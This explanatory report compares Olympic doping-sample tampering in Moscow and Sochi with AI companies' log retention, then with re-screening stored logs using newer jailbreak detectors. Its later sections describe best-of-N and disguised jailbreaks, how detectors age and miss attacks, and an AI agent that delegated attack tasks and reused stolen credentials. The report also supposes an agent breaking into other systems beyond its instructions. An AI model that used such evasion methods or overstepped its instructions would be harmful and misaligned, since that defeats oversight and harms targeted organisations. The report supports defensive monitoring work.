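When a medallist is disqualified, other athletes don't automatically move up. The IOC decides each case separately, and only after the disqualified athlete has exhausted every appeal. In June 2026 its executive board approved new medals for the women's 800 metres in London, almost 14 years after the race, according to Vedomosti's *Исполком МОК перераспределил медали в беге на 800 метров на ОИ-2012* (2026). That decision may not have followed from a retest, but it shows how long reallocating medals can take.

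One disqualification can affect several athletes. If the winner loses the gold medal, the runner-up can receive it, with silver going to the third-placed athlete and bronze to the fourth. For this reason, the IOC reallocated 46 medals after the London retests, nearly half of them bronze, although it withdrew only 31.

The new ranking after disqualifications can still be wrong. In the men's 94-kilogram weightlifting event in London, all three medallists and five other lifters failed retests. Six of the eight had originally finished in the top ten. Anyone who inherits a medal in such an event originally finished fourth or lower, and may not have given a sample. At Rio, officials were supposed to test the top five in every event so that the IOC could reallocate medals safely. Bouchez and Guillou report that officials did this only in the highest-risk sports, and not in every event in those sports.

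A medal awarded years late corrects the record and lets the athlete use the title from then on, but it cannot restore the ceremony or the sponsorship and funding that might have followed at the time. The athlete may also have retired in the meantime, perhaps because of the original result.

Reallocating results may not help athletes who lost a place in a final. The Bulgarian sprinter Ivet Lalova, one of the seven Rio cases of January 2026, had finished eighth in the women's 200 metres, and her sample contained ostarine, another SARM. Ella Nelson of Australia had finished third in their semi-final, behind Lalova, and was the fastest runner not to reach the final. Nelson cannot run that final even if CAS upholds the finding, and according to AP, the 200 metres in Rio was the only Olympic event of her career.

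## Russia's laboratories: stored samples in the hands of the tested side

No Russian athlete tested positive during the 2012 London Games. The IOC had kept the samples, so later retests were possible, and they found 21 Russian violations by Wassong's count. In Moscow, the laboratory that tested Russian athletes also stored their samples, and it took orders from officials who wanted those athletes to win.

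Grigory Rodchenkov, the laboratory's former director, described the arrangement to The New York Times in May 2016. WADA asked Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate, and he published reports that July and December. He concluded that Russia's sports ministry had directed a cover-up of doping between 2011 and 2015, with help from the laboratory and the FSB, the country's security service.

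### How positive tests disappeared in Moscow

The Moscow scheme got around the rule that a laboratory sees only a code number, not the athlete's name. The Court of Arbitration for Sport described the steps in a later ruling, *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020). When a first screening pointed to a banned drug, a go-between gave the bottle number to RUSADA, the national anti-doping agency, and got the athlete's name in return. The deputy sports minister then ordered the laboratory either to "save" the athlete or to "quarantine" the sample. To save an athlete, the staff stopped the analysis, reported a negative result to WADA's central database and changed their own records to match. McLaren (2016), in *The Independent Person 2nd Report*, counted more than 500 positive screenings that the laboratory had reported as negative.

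Rodchenkov worked both on detecting doping and on evading detection, so few people can have known better what the tests would miss. In 2012 his team published research on long-term metabolites, including those of DHCMT, the steroid for which many Olympic medallists were later disqualified. Meanwhile he was secretly developing a cocktail of drugs that would stay detectable only briefly.

The false results could be exposed if the bottles left Moscow, because another laboratory could open them and find the drug. In the autumn of 2012 WADA asked for 67 stored samples to be sent to its accredited laboratory in Lausanne. Rodchenkov knew that ten of the athletes had doped. He swapped or tampered with the urine in their A bottles, but he could not open the sealed B bottles, so testing both would have revealed a mismatch. The FSB then began work on the caps and first managed to remove some in February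 2013.

### Clean urine at the Sochi Games

Before the 2014 Winter Games in Sochi, officials collected clean urine from selected athletes and froze it. Those athletes could then keep doping up to the Games, and possibly during them, without worrying about when to stop. At night, someone passed their sample bottles through a hole in the wall from the secure laboratory into the room next door. An FSB officer took the B bottles away and returned them opened. The staff poured out the urine, refilled both bottles with the athlete's clean urine and passed them back through the hole. After the Games, according to McLaren, the Moscow laboratory swapped samples every month.

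Retesting with better instruments may find a drug that older ones missed, but it doesn't work against this kind of fraud because the stored urine never contained the drug.

### What the bottles revealed

McLaren wanted evidence that did not depend on Rodchenkov's word. Many witnesses feared retaliation, and nobody he interviewed had seen the caps come off. He hired a tool-mark specialist, who showed on unused Sochi bottles that a person could remove a cap and screw it back on without leaving signs an untrained eye would notice. Experts then found scratches inside caps when they examined 44 B bottles from the Games. McLaren is inconsistent about how many bottles had marks, but the marked ones included those of 12 medallists.

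The urine also contained evidence of the swap. The laboratory's staff had adjusted the density of some clean samples beforehand, which distorted their salt content. Eight Sochi samples had salt levels that are impossible in a healthy person, too high in six cases and too low in two.

DNA tests were of limited use. McLaren's experts tested samples from 19 of the protected athletes and found nothing wrong, because the replacement urine was the athletes' own. The tests did expose two women ice hockey players whose samples contained male DNA and who had not originally been on the protected list.

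Other bottles came from the Moscow laboratory. WADA's inspectors arrived there unannounced in December 2014, after a German television documentary about Russian doping, and seized more than 3,500 samples. McLaren later examined 26 samples that Rodchenkov had listed as dirty. Twenty-five of the B bottles had scratch marks, and the laboratory had not needed to open the one bottle without them. A single unmarked bottle is a very small control group, but it suggests that the scratches came from tampering rather than ordinary handling.

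McLaren linked more than 1,000 athletes to the scheme, without judging whether the evidence would convict any of them. According to Wassong, the IOC charged 43 athletes after retesting 311 samples from Sochi, and 30 of them won their appeals. A scratched cap shows that someone opened a bottle, but not what the original urine contained or whether the athlete knew about the swap.

### Two copies of one database

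The Moscow laboratory kept its results in a database called the laboratory information management system (LIMS). McLaren asked for its computer records in 2016 and did not get them. Russia's Investigative Committee, a police agency under the president's control, had also sealed off the stored samples as evidence in a criminal case.

In October 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the laboratory's database covering samples from January 2012 to August 2015. It contained positive screening results that the laboratory had never confirmed or reported. WADA still needed the raw measurements and the urine to separate real violations from false alarms.

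WADA made a controversial bargain to get the Moscow laboratory's data and stored samples. It had declared RUSADA in breach of the Code in 2015, but reinstated the agency in September 2018 on condition that Russia supplied authentic data by the end of the year. Russia missed the deadline. In January 2019 a three-person team copied the data from the laboratory's servers, instruments and computers, according to the International Paralympic Committee's *WADA retrieves data from Moscow Laboratory*. The team left with more than 23 terabytes. In April Russia sent 2,262 stored samples.

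The official copy of the data did not match the whistleblower's. WADA's compliance committee found that hundreds of positive screening results had disappeared from it and that someone had deleted or altered the files behind them (Sports Integrity Initiative, 2019). A follow-up article reported that the Investigative Committee took three hard drives from the laboratory on 21 July 2016, three days after McLaren published his first report, and that a vast number of files vanished from 12 instrument computers between then and 25 July (Sports Integrity Initiative, 2019). Other changes took place in January 2019, while WADA's team was copying the data.

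Someone had also added forged messages to the database that made it look as if Rodchenkov had run a private scheme to extort money from athletes, according to WADA's (2021) legal note on the case that followed.

A mismatch alone does not show which copy is genuine, since a whistleblower can also forge a file. WADA's forensic experts therefore looked for traces of editing in the official copy. They reported back-dated files, securely erased files and commands missing from the system's logs. RUSADA blamed routine operations and unstable computers. The Court of Arbitration for Sport rejected that explanation and said it would have reached the same finding under a stricter standard of proof. It noted that the changes took place while the laboratory was supposedly a "crime scene" under police supervision.

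### A shorter sanction than WADA wanted

The court punished the tampering but not the doping scheme. WADA had gained the power to bring such a case against a national agency only in April 2018, four years after Sochi. RUSADA argued that it could not be responsible for a laboratory it did not control, but the arbitrators held it strictly liable, much as the Code holds athletes strictly liable for what is in their urine. They reasoned that otherwise a government could interfere with the evidence and its anti-doping agency would escape any consequence.

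WADA asked for four years of sanctions. The arbitrators imposed two, ending on 16 December 2022, citing proportionality and the need to encourage young Russians to take part in clean sport, according to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS Decision in the Arbitration WADA v. RUSADA* (2020). During that time Russia could not host or bid for the Olympics or world championships, and its athletes competed there without their flag or anthem. RUSADA also had to pay 1.27 million US dollars towards the cost of investigating the data.

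WADA had wanted Russian athletes to show that they had no connection with the altered data before they could compete. The arbitrators rejected this requirement as too heavy a burden, because an athlete might have to search 23 terabytes of data to meet it. Their decision seems fair to athletes who had no access to the database, but it also let athletes compete if someone had successfully erased their positive results. The arbitrators accepted that the deletions would probably make dopers harder to identify.

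### Sanctions from the recovered data

Investigators recovered large amounts of the altered or deleted data, according to SwimSwam's *Seven Russian Aquatic Athletes Among More than 300 Sanctioned*. By April 2026, sports bodies had used the Moscow evidence to impose 302 sanctions on 291 Russian athletes in 22 sports, with four cases still undecided (Nair, 2026, *Doping-Russian doping investigation hits milestone with over 300 sanctions, says WADA*). Weightlifters accounted for 107 of the cases. Nobody knows how many more cases complete data would have produced.

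A positive screening is weaker evidence than a confirmed laboratory finding, so prosecutors had to support it with other evidence. The Athletics Integrity Unit's *Howman* (2026) describes how the unit, which handles doping cases in athletics, compared the database with McLaren's evidence and retested stored samples where that could help. The unit won 66 cases. One was against Tatyana Tomashova, who had finished fourth in the women's 1500 metres in London and moved up to silver when two runners ahead of her were disqualified for doping. She then lost the silver because of evidence from the database.

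WADA's president, Witold Bańka, has defended the 2018 bargain by saying that the agency could not have obtained the critical evidence without it. The raw data and the stored urine did both come through that agreement. But WADA could recognise the gaps in the official copy of the data largely because it already had the whistleblower's copy. With only the official copy, it might have mistaken hundreds of deleted positives for clean tests.

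### The 23 Chinese swimmers

In China, the dispute was about who decided the case, not about missing evidence. At a domestic meet at the start of 2021, 23 elite swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug. The laboratory reported the results, but China's national agency, CHINADA, concluded that a hotel kitchen had contaminated the swimmers' food. It suspended nobody, found no rule violation and announced nothing. WADA reviewed the decision and did not appeal. Several of the swimmers then won medals at the Tokyo Games. The public learned of the case only in April 2024, when The New York Times and the German broadcaster ARD reported it.

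WADA argued that it lacked the evidence to win an appeal. The amounts of the drug were tiny, the swimmers had stayed in the same hotel, and some had tested both positive and negative within days, which WADA said did not fit deliberate doping. Critics, led by USADA's chief executive, Travis Tygart, replied that CHINADA should have provisionally suspended the swimmers and made the cases public even if it believed the explanation. They also pointed out that nobody had shown how a prescription drug got into the kitchen, and that China's security ministry had collected the evidence there.

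WADA commissioned a review from Eric Cottier, a former Swiss prosecutor. In 2024 he found no sign that WADA had favoured China and judged its decision not to appeal reasonable. He also found that CHINADA had not followed the proper procedure. His findings are evidence against a cover-up by WADA, but they don't settle whether contamination occurred. That became much harder to check because China carried out the only on-site investigation.

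### Who collects, who stores and who decides

The main institutional response to the Russian scandal was to create the International Testing Agency (ITA), so that sports bodies would not have to police themselves. According to Wassong, its board has four experts with no active role in sport or politics, alongside representatives of the IOC, the federations and the athletes. WADA sends an observer who can't vote. The IOC promised 30 million US dollars to start the agency but now supplies only 9 percent of its annual budget of 60 million. Most of the rest comes from federations and event organisers, which reduces the IOC's influence but leaves the ITA dependent on customers who may not want a scandal.

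Some cases based on the Moscow data went through the new arrangement. WADA sent the ITA its evidence on Russian wrestlers' samples from 2012, so neither Russia's wrestling officials nor RUSADA had to decide whether to pursue the wrestlers. The ITA (2023) reported that those it named had admitted violations and accepted two-year bans.

National agencies, some of them government bodies, still run many tests and judge many cases. The ITA would not automatically have handled the Chinese swimmers' results. In such cases the outside check is WADA's right to appeal, and how well that works depends on the file the national agency sends.

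Central storage addresses the weakness that Moscow exploited, because the ITA keeps samples out of reach of the athletes' own officials. But it protects a sample only after it arrives. At Sochi the swaps took place during the Games, before the bottles left Russia, so a secure freezer elsewhere would have preserved the substituted urine. To prevent such swaps, someone independent has to control the sample from the start.

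Records need the same protection as samples. Since 2012 WADA has required laboratories to report every result to its central database, and in 2014 it added steroid profiles. The Moscow laboratory sent false entries, but even these had some value, because McLaren could later compare them with the laboratory's internal files and show that it had lied. A copy of a record is most useful if it leaves the laboratory automatically, before anyone has a reason to change it.

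AI logs are easy to copy in this way. On the day it writes each log, a company could also give an outside body a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the log's contents. If someone later edited the log, it would no longer match the code, but only a full copy could restore missing text. Where customers hold their own logs, an AI company investigating a customer would depend on the suspect for evidence, as WADA did in Moscow.

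## How long AI companies keep logs, and who holds them

Sports bodies may store a urine sample for ten years, but AI companies usually delete a business customer's prompts and answers after about 30 days. If the customer has a zero data retention agreement, the company stores none of the text after processing it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded that these agreements could hide serious misuse from them. They spent the second half of the year changing the rules for their strongest models, while banks, law firms and other regulated businesses objected to letting an AI company keep their conversations.

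### What the companies ordinarily keep

Many businesses use AI models through an API, a connection between the model and their own software. By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The logs may include prompts, answers and classifier results. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. A few API features store conversations until the customer deletes them.

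*Security & governance*, an unofficial guide to Claude for executives, gives the same 30-day default for Anthropic's API. Chats in the Team and Enterprise versions of Claude stay until a user deletes them, and Anthropic then removes them from its systems within 30 days. According to the guide, Anthropic can keep material that violates its usage policy for up to two years.

Consumers cannot choose zero data retention. OpenAI does not offer it on ChatGPT's free or paid personal plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Anthropic also stores consumers' chats, and in 2025 it began keeping them for up to five years if the consumer let it train models on them. An AI company may therefore have a longer record of someone who chats with its model for free than of a large business that uses the same model through the API.

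AI companies keep flagged conversations longest and delete unflagged ones first. For re-screening, the reverse would be better, because a detector has already caught the flagged conversations. If a jailbreak fools every detector, the conversation goes unflagged, and the company is likely to delete it before a better detector exists.

Under zero data retention agreements, Anthropic still keeps its classifiers' results, and it may store text where it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse. But a result records only what the classifier concluded at the time, and a newer classifier could not recheck conversations whose text was not kept.

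### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners. To use either model, customers had to accept storage of their prompts and answers for at least 30 days, under the policy in Anthropic's *Covered Models*. The rule also applied to customers who used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Organisations with zero data retention agreements could keep them for older Claude models, and nothing changed for organisations that had never had one.

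Anthropic introduced the rule because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same request, often hundreds of times, until one version gets past the safeguards. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters another example, according to Axios. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation might come from a security team, but together they look more like preparation for an attack.

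Real operations can be harder to follow. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

These examples justify keeping logs for some time, but they don't explain why the period should be 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic has argued only for "a meaningful period of time". An attacker who leaves more than a month between steps could still escape a detector that looks back 30 days.

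By default, Anthropic lets none of its staff read stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

The company still expected the rule to be unpopular, and said in an August risk report quoted by Axios that it could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models.

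Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes regulated businesses' practical objections to Anthropic storing their data. They would have to notify all their customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Many must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. The businesses accepted that a person should check an alert, but wanted one of their own employees to do it.

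### Leaving the logs with the customer

OpenAI did not follow Anthropic's rule. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, described in its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer stores the prompts and answers on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's automated systems read related conversations together. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use this to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can appeal and choose to share the underlying text to support its case.

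OpenAI also offered to store the text on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In both versions, it still keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for its staff to review, because US law requires it to report such material.

On 1 September, 13 days after OpenAI's preview, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). The preview may have affected the timing but probably not the design, since Anthropic had developed EFS with more than 100 customers, and security chiefs from large US banks had spent months on it. EFS also lets customers store the text in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems search recent traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. According to Pogorelec, each alert is a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or answers and can be fed into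 the customer's existing security software.

EFS was not ready in September, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention in the meantime. Three weeks earlier, it had called retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. Anthropic presumably judged these customers unlikely to misuse the models, but it also gave up the ability to detect a thief using their accounts over many sessions. Detectors developed later can't find such misuse either, because the text was not stored.

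Under EFS, the customer rather than Anthropic stores the logs, and Anthropic's detectors still scan them. Willing describes the change as Anthropic dropping its retention requirement, but that is true only of the temporary arrangement.

### The rules in December 2026

The 30-day rule remains Anthropic's default for its strongest models. The November version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both added on 9 November. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) began to reach customers on 23 November, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). EFS is now in public beta, with support for Microsoft's cloud still to come. Eligible customers who are waiting for EFS can use the Fable models, but not Mythos, with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic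 may withdraw that option, for instance in response to misuse.

OpenAI still offers ordinary zero data retention to customers it approves, as well as the version with Private Safety Processing, but it reserves the right to withhold both for particular models and customers. It can then move a customer to Private Retention, in which it stores the text but bars its staff from reading it unless the law requires them to. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can instead impose Safety Retention, which allows it to keep flagged text and have staff read it.

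OpenAI notifies the customer in writing before either change. This notice is fair to an honest business that has promised its own clients confidentiality, but it also lets a dishonest customer know that logging is about to begin. Doping control officers, by contrast, often arrive unannounced.

The table compares the main arrangements. Customers choose each EFS feature separately, so the EFS row shows the arrangement for a customer who has chosen customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review.

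| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who holds the keys | What the detector reads | Who sees an alert | What happens to flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day default | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The same company, unless the customer adds its own keys | Up to 30 days of requests together | Anthropic's approved reviewers | Reviewers may read it, and Anthropic may keep it longer |
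| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer | Customer | A rolling window of requests | Customer | The customer's staff investigate |
| OpenAI's API default | OpenAI | OpenAI | Up to 30 days of logs | OpenAI | OpenAI may keep it longer |
| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Customer | Customer | Related requests together | Customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity | It stays with the customer, who may share it |
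| Ordinary zero data retention | Nobody | Nobody | Each request separately | The AI company sees the classifier's result | The company discards it, with narrow exceptions |

The two newer systems differ most in what the AI company learns. OpenAI receives a signal it can act on. In Anthropic's description of EFS, alerts go to the customer, and "their people take it from there". Anthropic can still block single requests with its real-time classifiers, but it seems to rely on the customer to stop misuse that is visible only across many requests.

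### Laws that limit or require storage

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets no fixed limit on how long companies can store personal data. A company must have a specific purpose for keeping the data and must delete it once it is no longer needed for that purpose. Preventing misuse can be such a purpose, and OpenAI lists it, including the monitoring of content, in its European privacy policy.

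The GDPR protects personal data, not trade secrets, and it allows a business to use an outside company to process personal data under a suitable contract. Willing therefore goes too far in writing that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* more accurately calls storage by the AI company "awkward to sign off" under the GDPR and the rules for health and financial records.

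US health rules don't prohibit data retention outright either. Health-care customers that have signed OpenAI's agreement on medical data can use some of its services even when OpenAI retains that data. Many objections to the 30-day rule therefore seem to concern contracts, approvals and trust more than legal bans.

A two-year rule would be harder to defend in Europe. A company would have to store the conversations of millions of innocent users to catch a few offenders with a detector that might never exist. Anti-doping bodies can justify storing samples more easily because they test far fewer people, who accept storage as a condition of competing.

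The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit, to record events automatically. Both the provider and the organisation that uses the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. The EU planned to apply these duties from August 2026 but has moved to postpone them.

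The AI Act may do little to help with re-screening. An event log can show when a system ran and what it decided without containing the whole conversation. The Act also doesn't classify a general-purpose chatbot as high-risk just because someone could misuse it.

Courts can also stop AI companies from deleting logs. In May 2025, a US judge hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, a duty that lasted until that September. The order was unrelated to misuse, but it showed customers that an AI company cannot always keep a promise to delete their conversations. Zero data retention protects customers better because the company stores no text that a court could order it to preserve.

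### How many cases 30 days would cover

Suppose someone uses a new jailbreak today and the company later develops a detector that recognises it. The log helps only if it still exists by then. As an illustration, assume that the wait is exponentially distributed with a mean of six months. This means that if the detector has not arrived yet, it is equally likely to arrive in any coming month, however long the company has already waited. The share of cases in which the log outlasts the wait is:

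share covered = 1 − e^(−retention period ÷ mean wait)

If logs are kept for 30 days, the exponent is 30 days ÷ 183 days, or about 0.16, and the share is about 15 percent. If they are kept for two years, the exponent is 24 months ÷ 6 months, or 4, and the share is about 98 percent. The last column of the table shows the results if detectors take two years to arrive on average.

| Retention period | Covered if the mean wait is six months | Covered if the mean wait is two years |
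|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15% | 4% |
| Six months | 63% | 22% |
| One year | 86% | 39% |
| Two years | 98% | 63% |
| Ten years | Over 99.9% | 99% |

If the mean is six months, extending storage from 30 days to six months adds 48 percentage points, while extending it from one year to two adds only 12. A company that wants most of the benefit without storing everything for years might therefore keep logs for six months to a year.

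The time companies take to learn of a jailbreak probably doesn't follow this curve. They may learn of many within days, for example through paid reports, and of others only after years or never. If so, keeping logs for 30 days would cover more cases than the formula suggests, and keeping them much longer would add less. The calculation also assumes that the new detector catches every case, and it leaves out false alarms.

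People who keep using a jailbreak are easier to catch than people who use it once. When a new detector is introduced, a 30-day log has conversations from everyone who used the jailbreak in the past month, even if they started a year ago, but not from anyone who stopped earlier. Someone who needed the model's help only once, to write a piece of ransomware, would probably escape.

### Searching customers' logs months later

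Under Anthropic's default rule, a new detector can search roughly the last 30 days of conversations, plus any older ones the company has kept for an investigation or a legal reason. EFS could allow a longer search because the customer controls the storage. Europa Press reports that customers must keep the text for 30 days, while The Stack reports that they store it under their own retention policies. Both may be right if 30 days is the minimum.

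Re-screening old text with a new detector also requires permission to read it. Anthropic's systems read a rolling window of traffic, and Help Net Security notes that the company has not said how long that window is. If a bank kept two years of logs and the detector looked back only one month, the other 23 months could not be re-screened unless the bank agreed to a wider search. The bank would also have to pay its cloud provider to store and read the data. On Amazon Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider runs the safeguards, so it would have to install the new detector.

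Private Safety Processing would need the same kind of agreement because the customer controls the storage or the keys. A contract could require customers to keep logs for a fixed period and let each new detector search them. Neither company included such a term in its announcement.

The privacy rules also make it harder to build better detectors. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not use text stored under EFS to train its models or classifiers. If a new jailbreak appears only in those logs, the company cannot train classifiers on it until someone reports it or uses it elsewhere.

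Separate storage may also make it harder to connect accounts. Anthropic says the most sophisticated misuse can spread over several sessions and accounts. Its detector could presumably compare accounts within one bank, but an attacker might split the work among accounts at several companies. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether EFS can combine signals from different customers.

### When the customer is the victim, and when it is the suspect

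Some of the misuse Anthropic has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. A thief's requests may look ordinary one at a time, but a detector that compares them with the account's usual traffic may detect the change. It makes sense to send the alert to the customer, who is a victim with good reason to investigate and knows better than Anthropic which employees should have been using the model at the time. Simply closing the account would punish the customer for the thief's actions.

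The customer's interests are less clear when one of its employees is responsible. Most businesses would want to stop an employee from using their account to attack someone else, but they might prefer to deal with it quietly. China's anti-doping agency had a similar choice when 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive, and it announced nothing. An AI agent may also go beyond its instructions and break into another system, and the business would then have to decide whether to report its own mistake.

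EFS sends alerts to the customer, even when the customer is the one misusing the model. A criminal group with a front company could ignore the alert and delete the logs, or withdraw the encryption key so that no detector could read them. The problem was similar in Moscow, where the laboratory that stored the samples was also working to protect the athletes.

At Sochi, officials replaced the urine before the laboratory tested it, but an AI customer cannot replace a prompt before the model and its real-time classifiers process it. Another difference is that AI companies choose which customers may use these arrangements, so a front company would first have to pass their checks. Those checks may be weaker for indirect customers, because Anthropic allows some products built on Claude to offer temporary zero data retention to their own business customers.

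OpenAI's system reduces the risk because OpenAI can act on an alert even if the customer then deletes everything. But without the text, OpenAI cannot check for itself whether the alert was false. A customer can share the conversation to clear its name, but a dishonest customer can edit the conversation first or share only the harmless parts.

If OpenAI kept a digital fingerprint of each log its customers hold, it could detect an edited or missing log without storing any readable text. It could then add a contract term allowing it to cut off customers who cannot produce matching logs, much as sports bodies ban athletes who refuse a test.

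## Re-screening old AI conversations with better detectors

Keeping conversation logs for a year helps only if next year's detector finds misuse that today's detector missed. Published tests suggest it would, because jailbreaks change and older detectors catch fewer of them over time. Precision is the harder problem when a search covers a billion conversations, nearly all of them harmless.

### How quickly a detector goes out of date

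*JailbreaksOverTime*, a Berkeley paper, measures how detectors age using about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Most of the jailbreak prompts came from JailbreakChat, a website where users shared jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers could not see how often people used each jailbreak, so they simulated usage from the votes. For each day they drew ten prompts, favouring either the most popular jailbreaks or those gaining votes fastest. The resulting 3,000 prompts combine only 76 distinct jailbreaks with many different harmful requests. The other 900 came from internet forums, and the researchers checked them by hand.

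A detector was trained on human-labeled data from the first month and then left unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent.

The researchers also tested a detector that labelled new prompts itself, and each week they retrained it as if those labels were correct. It did as well as a detector retrained every week on human labels. Self-labelling worked because jailbreaks changed slowly, so each week's prompts resembled earlier ones. But when the detector started with only one week of human labels, it did slightly worse than one that was never updated, probably because it was being trained on its own labelling errors.

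Self-labelling fails on attacks that look nothing like the training data, so the researchers also built active monitoring, which judges a prompt by its effects, as a bioassay does. If the model's reply to a prompt looks harmful, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request attached to it. The system then combines the jailbreak with each of ten other harmful requests, all about different kinds of harm, and sends them to a test model. If the replies cover at least five kinds of harm, the system classifies the prompt as a jailbreak. If the test model refuses, the original was probably just a harmful question that the first model happened to answer.

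| Method | Harmless prompts flagged | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 0.1% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| Active monitoring, all attempts | 1% | 81.5% |
| Active monitoring, jailbreaks that produced a harmful reply | 1% | 95.9% |

On two types of machine-generated attack that the benchmark does not include, active monitoring caught 51 and 79 percent of the successful attacks, while the self-labelling detector caught 10 and 14 percent. Active monitoring looks weaker in the table, which does not include these attacks.

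*JailbreaksOverTime* tests how detectors adapt to new traffic but does not re-screen old traffic. Each week's detector screens only the following week's prompts, and a jailbreak that the June detector missed stays in the training data with the label "harmless". The figures still allow a rough estimate of what re-screening would find. Out of 1,000 jailbreaks in the last month, the unchanged detector would miss about 55 and the updated one about 3, so a company that had relied on the old detector could find about 52 by re-screening. It could find far more after a completely new type of attack, because the old detector would have missed almost nine in ten.

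Real drift may be faster than this. The researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, and they left out jailbreaks that unfold over several messages.

### Asking a general model instead

A company can also switch to a more capable kind of detector. In 2025, many detectors on the market were small, specialised systems. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five of them with general language models that were simply asked whether a prompt was harmful.

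The BELLS benchmark contains 990 plain prompts, ranging from benign to harmful across 11 categories of harm, and more than 5,000 disguised versions. Some versions encode the request, some wrap it in a story, and others come from an attacking model that reworded the request until it worked.

| Detector | Type | Plain harmful requests caught | Disguised requests caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
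| GPT-4 | General | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| NeMo | Specialised, built on GPT-3.5 | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

The study's summary table appears to swap the headings for plain and disguised requests. The order here matches the study's detailed results for each category of harm.

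LLM Guard caught most of the disguised harmful requests but almost none of the plain ones. It seems to have learned to recognize jailbreaks but not harmful content. It would therefore be of little use for searching logs for plainly worded harmful questions that a model had answered.

Mariaccia and colleagues also found that general models often answer questions they can recognise as harmful. Claude 3.7 did so in up to 30 percent of cases and Mistral Large in more than half. A company could therefore find some misuse by asking the same model to judge its own past conversations, without waiting for a better detector.

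The models in BELLS are now old, and the benchmark covers only single prompts. It also leaves out the large AI companies' private detectors, which outsiders could not test. Its best result would still be too imprecise for re-screening everything, since a 1.5 percent false alarm rate means 15 million false flags in a billion harmless conversations.

Running a different detector can help even if it is no better overall. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested published jailbreak techniques against several filters and found that nearly every technique could be detected by at least one of them. The filters failed on different attacks. When one technique hid harmful requests inside code, OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 3 percent of the prompts aimed at one model, while two specialised filters flagged all of them. But a company that acts on a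 flag from any filter also gets false alarms from every filter.

### Reading activations instead of text

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model calculates internally as it processes each token (a word or part of a word). The monitor adds little computation because the model has already calculated the activations.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI described such a monitor for their company's model, Beam, in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026). They trained it on about 52,000 conversations, which a language model had divided into more than a million labelled chunks, each with one request, action or explanation. Some conversations came from real use, some from outside suppliers and some from an automated attacker that tried to make a model misbehave.

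The researchers then tested the activation monitor on 6,282 other conversations. They set thresholds for the monitor and for Kimi K3, a general model that read the text, so that each flagged at most 5 percent of the harmless conversations in a separate set. The monitor caught 93.1 percent of the harmful chunks, and Kimi K3 caught 72.7 percent.

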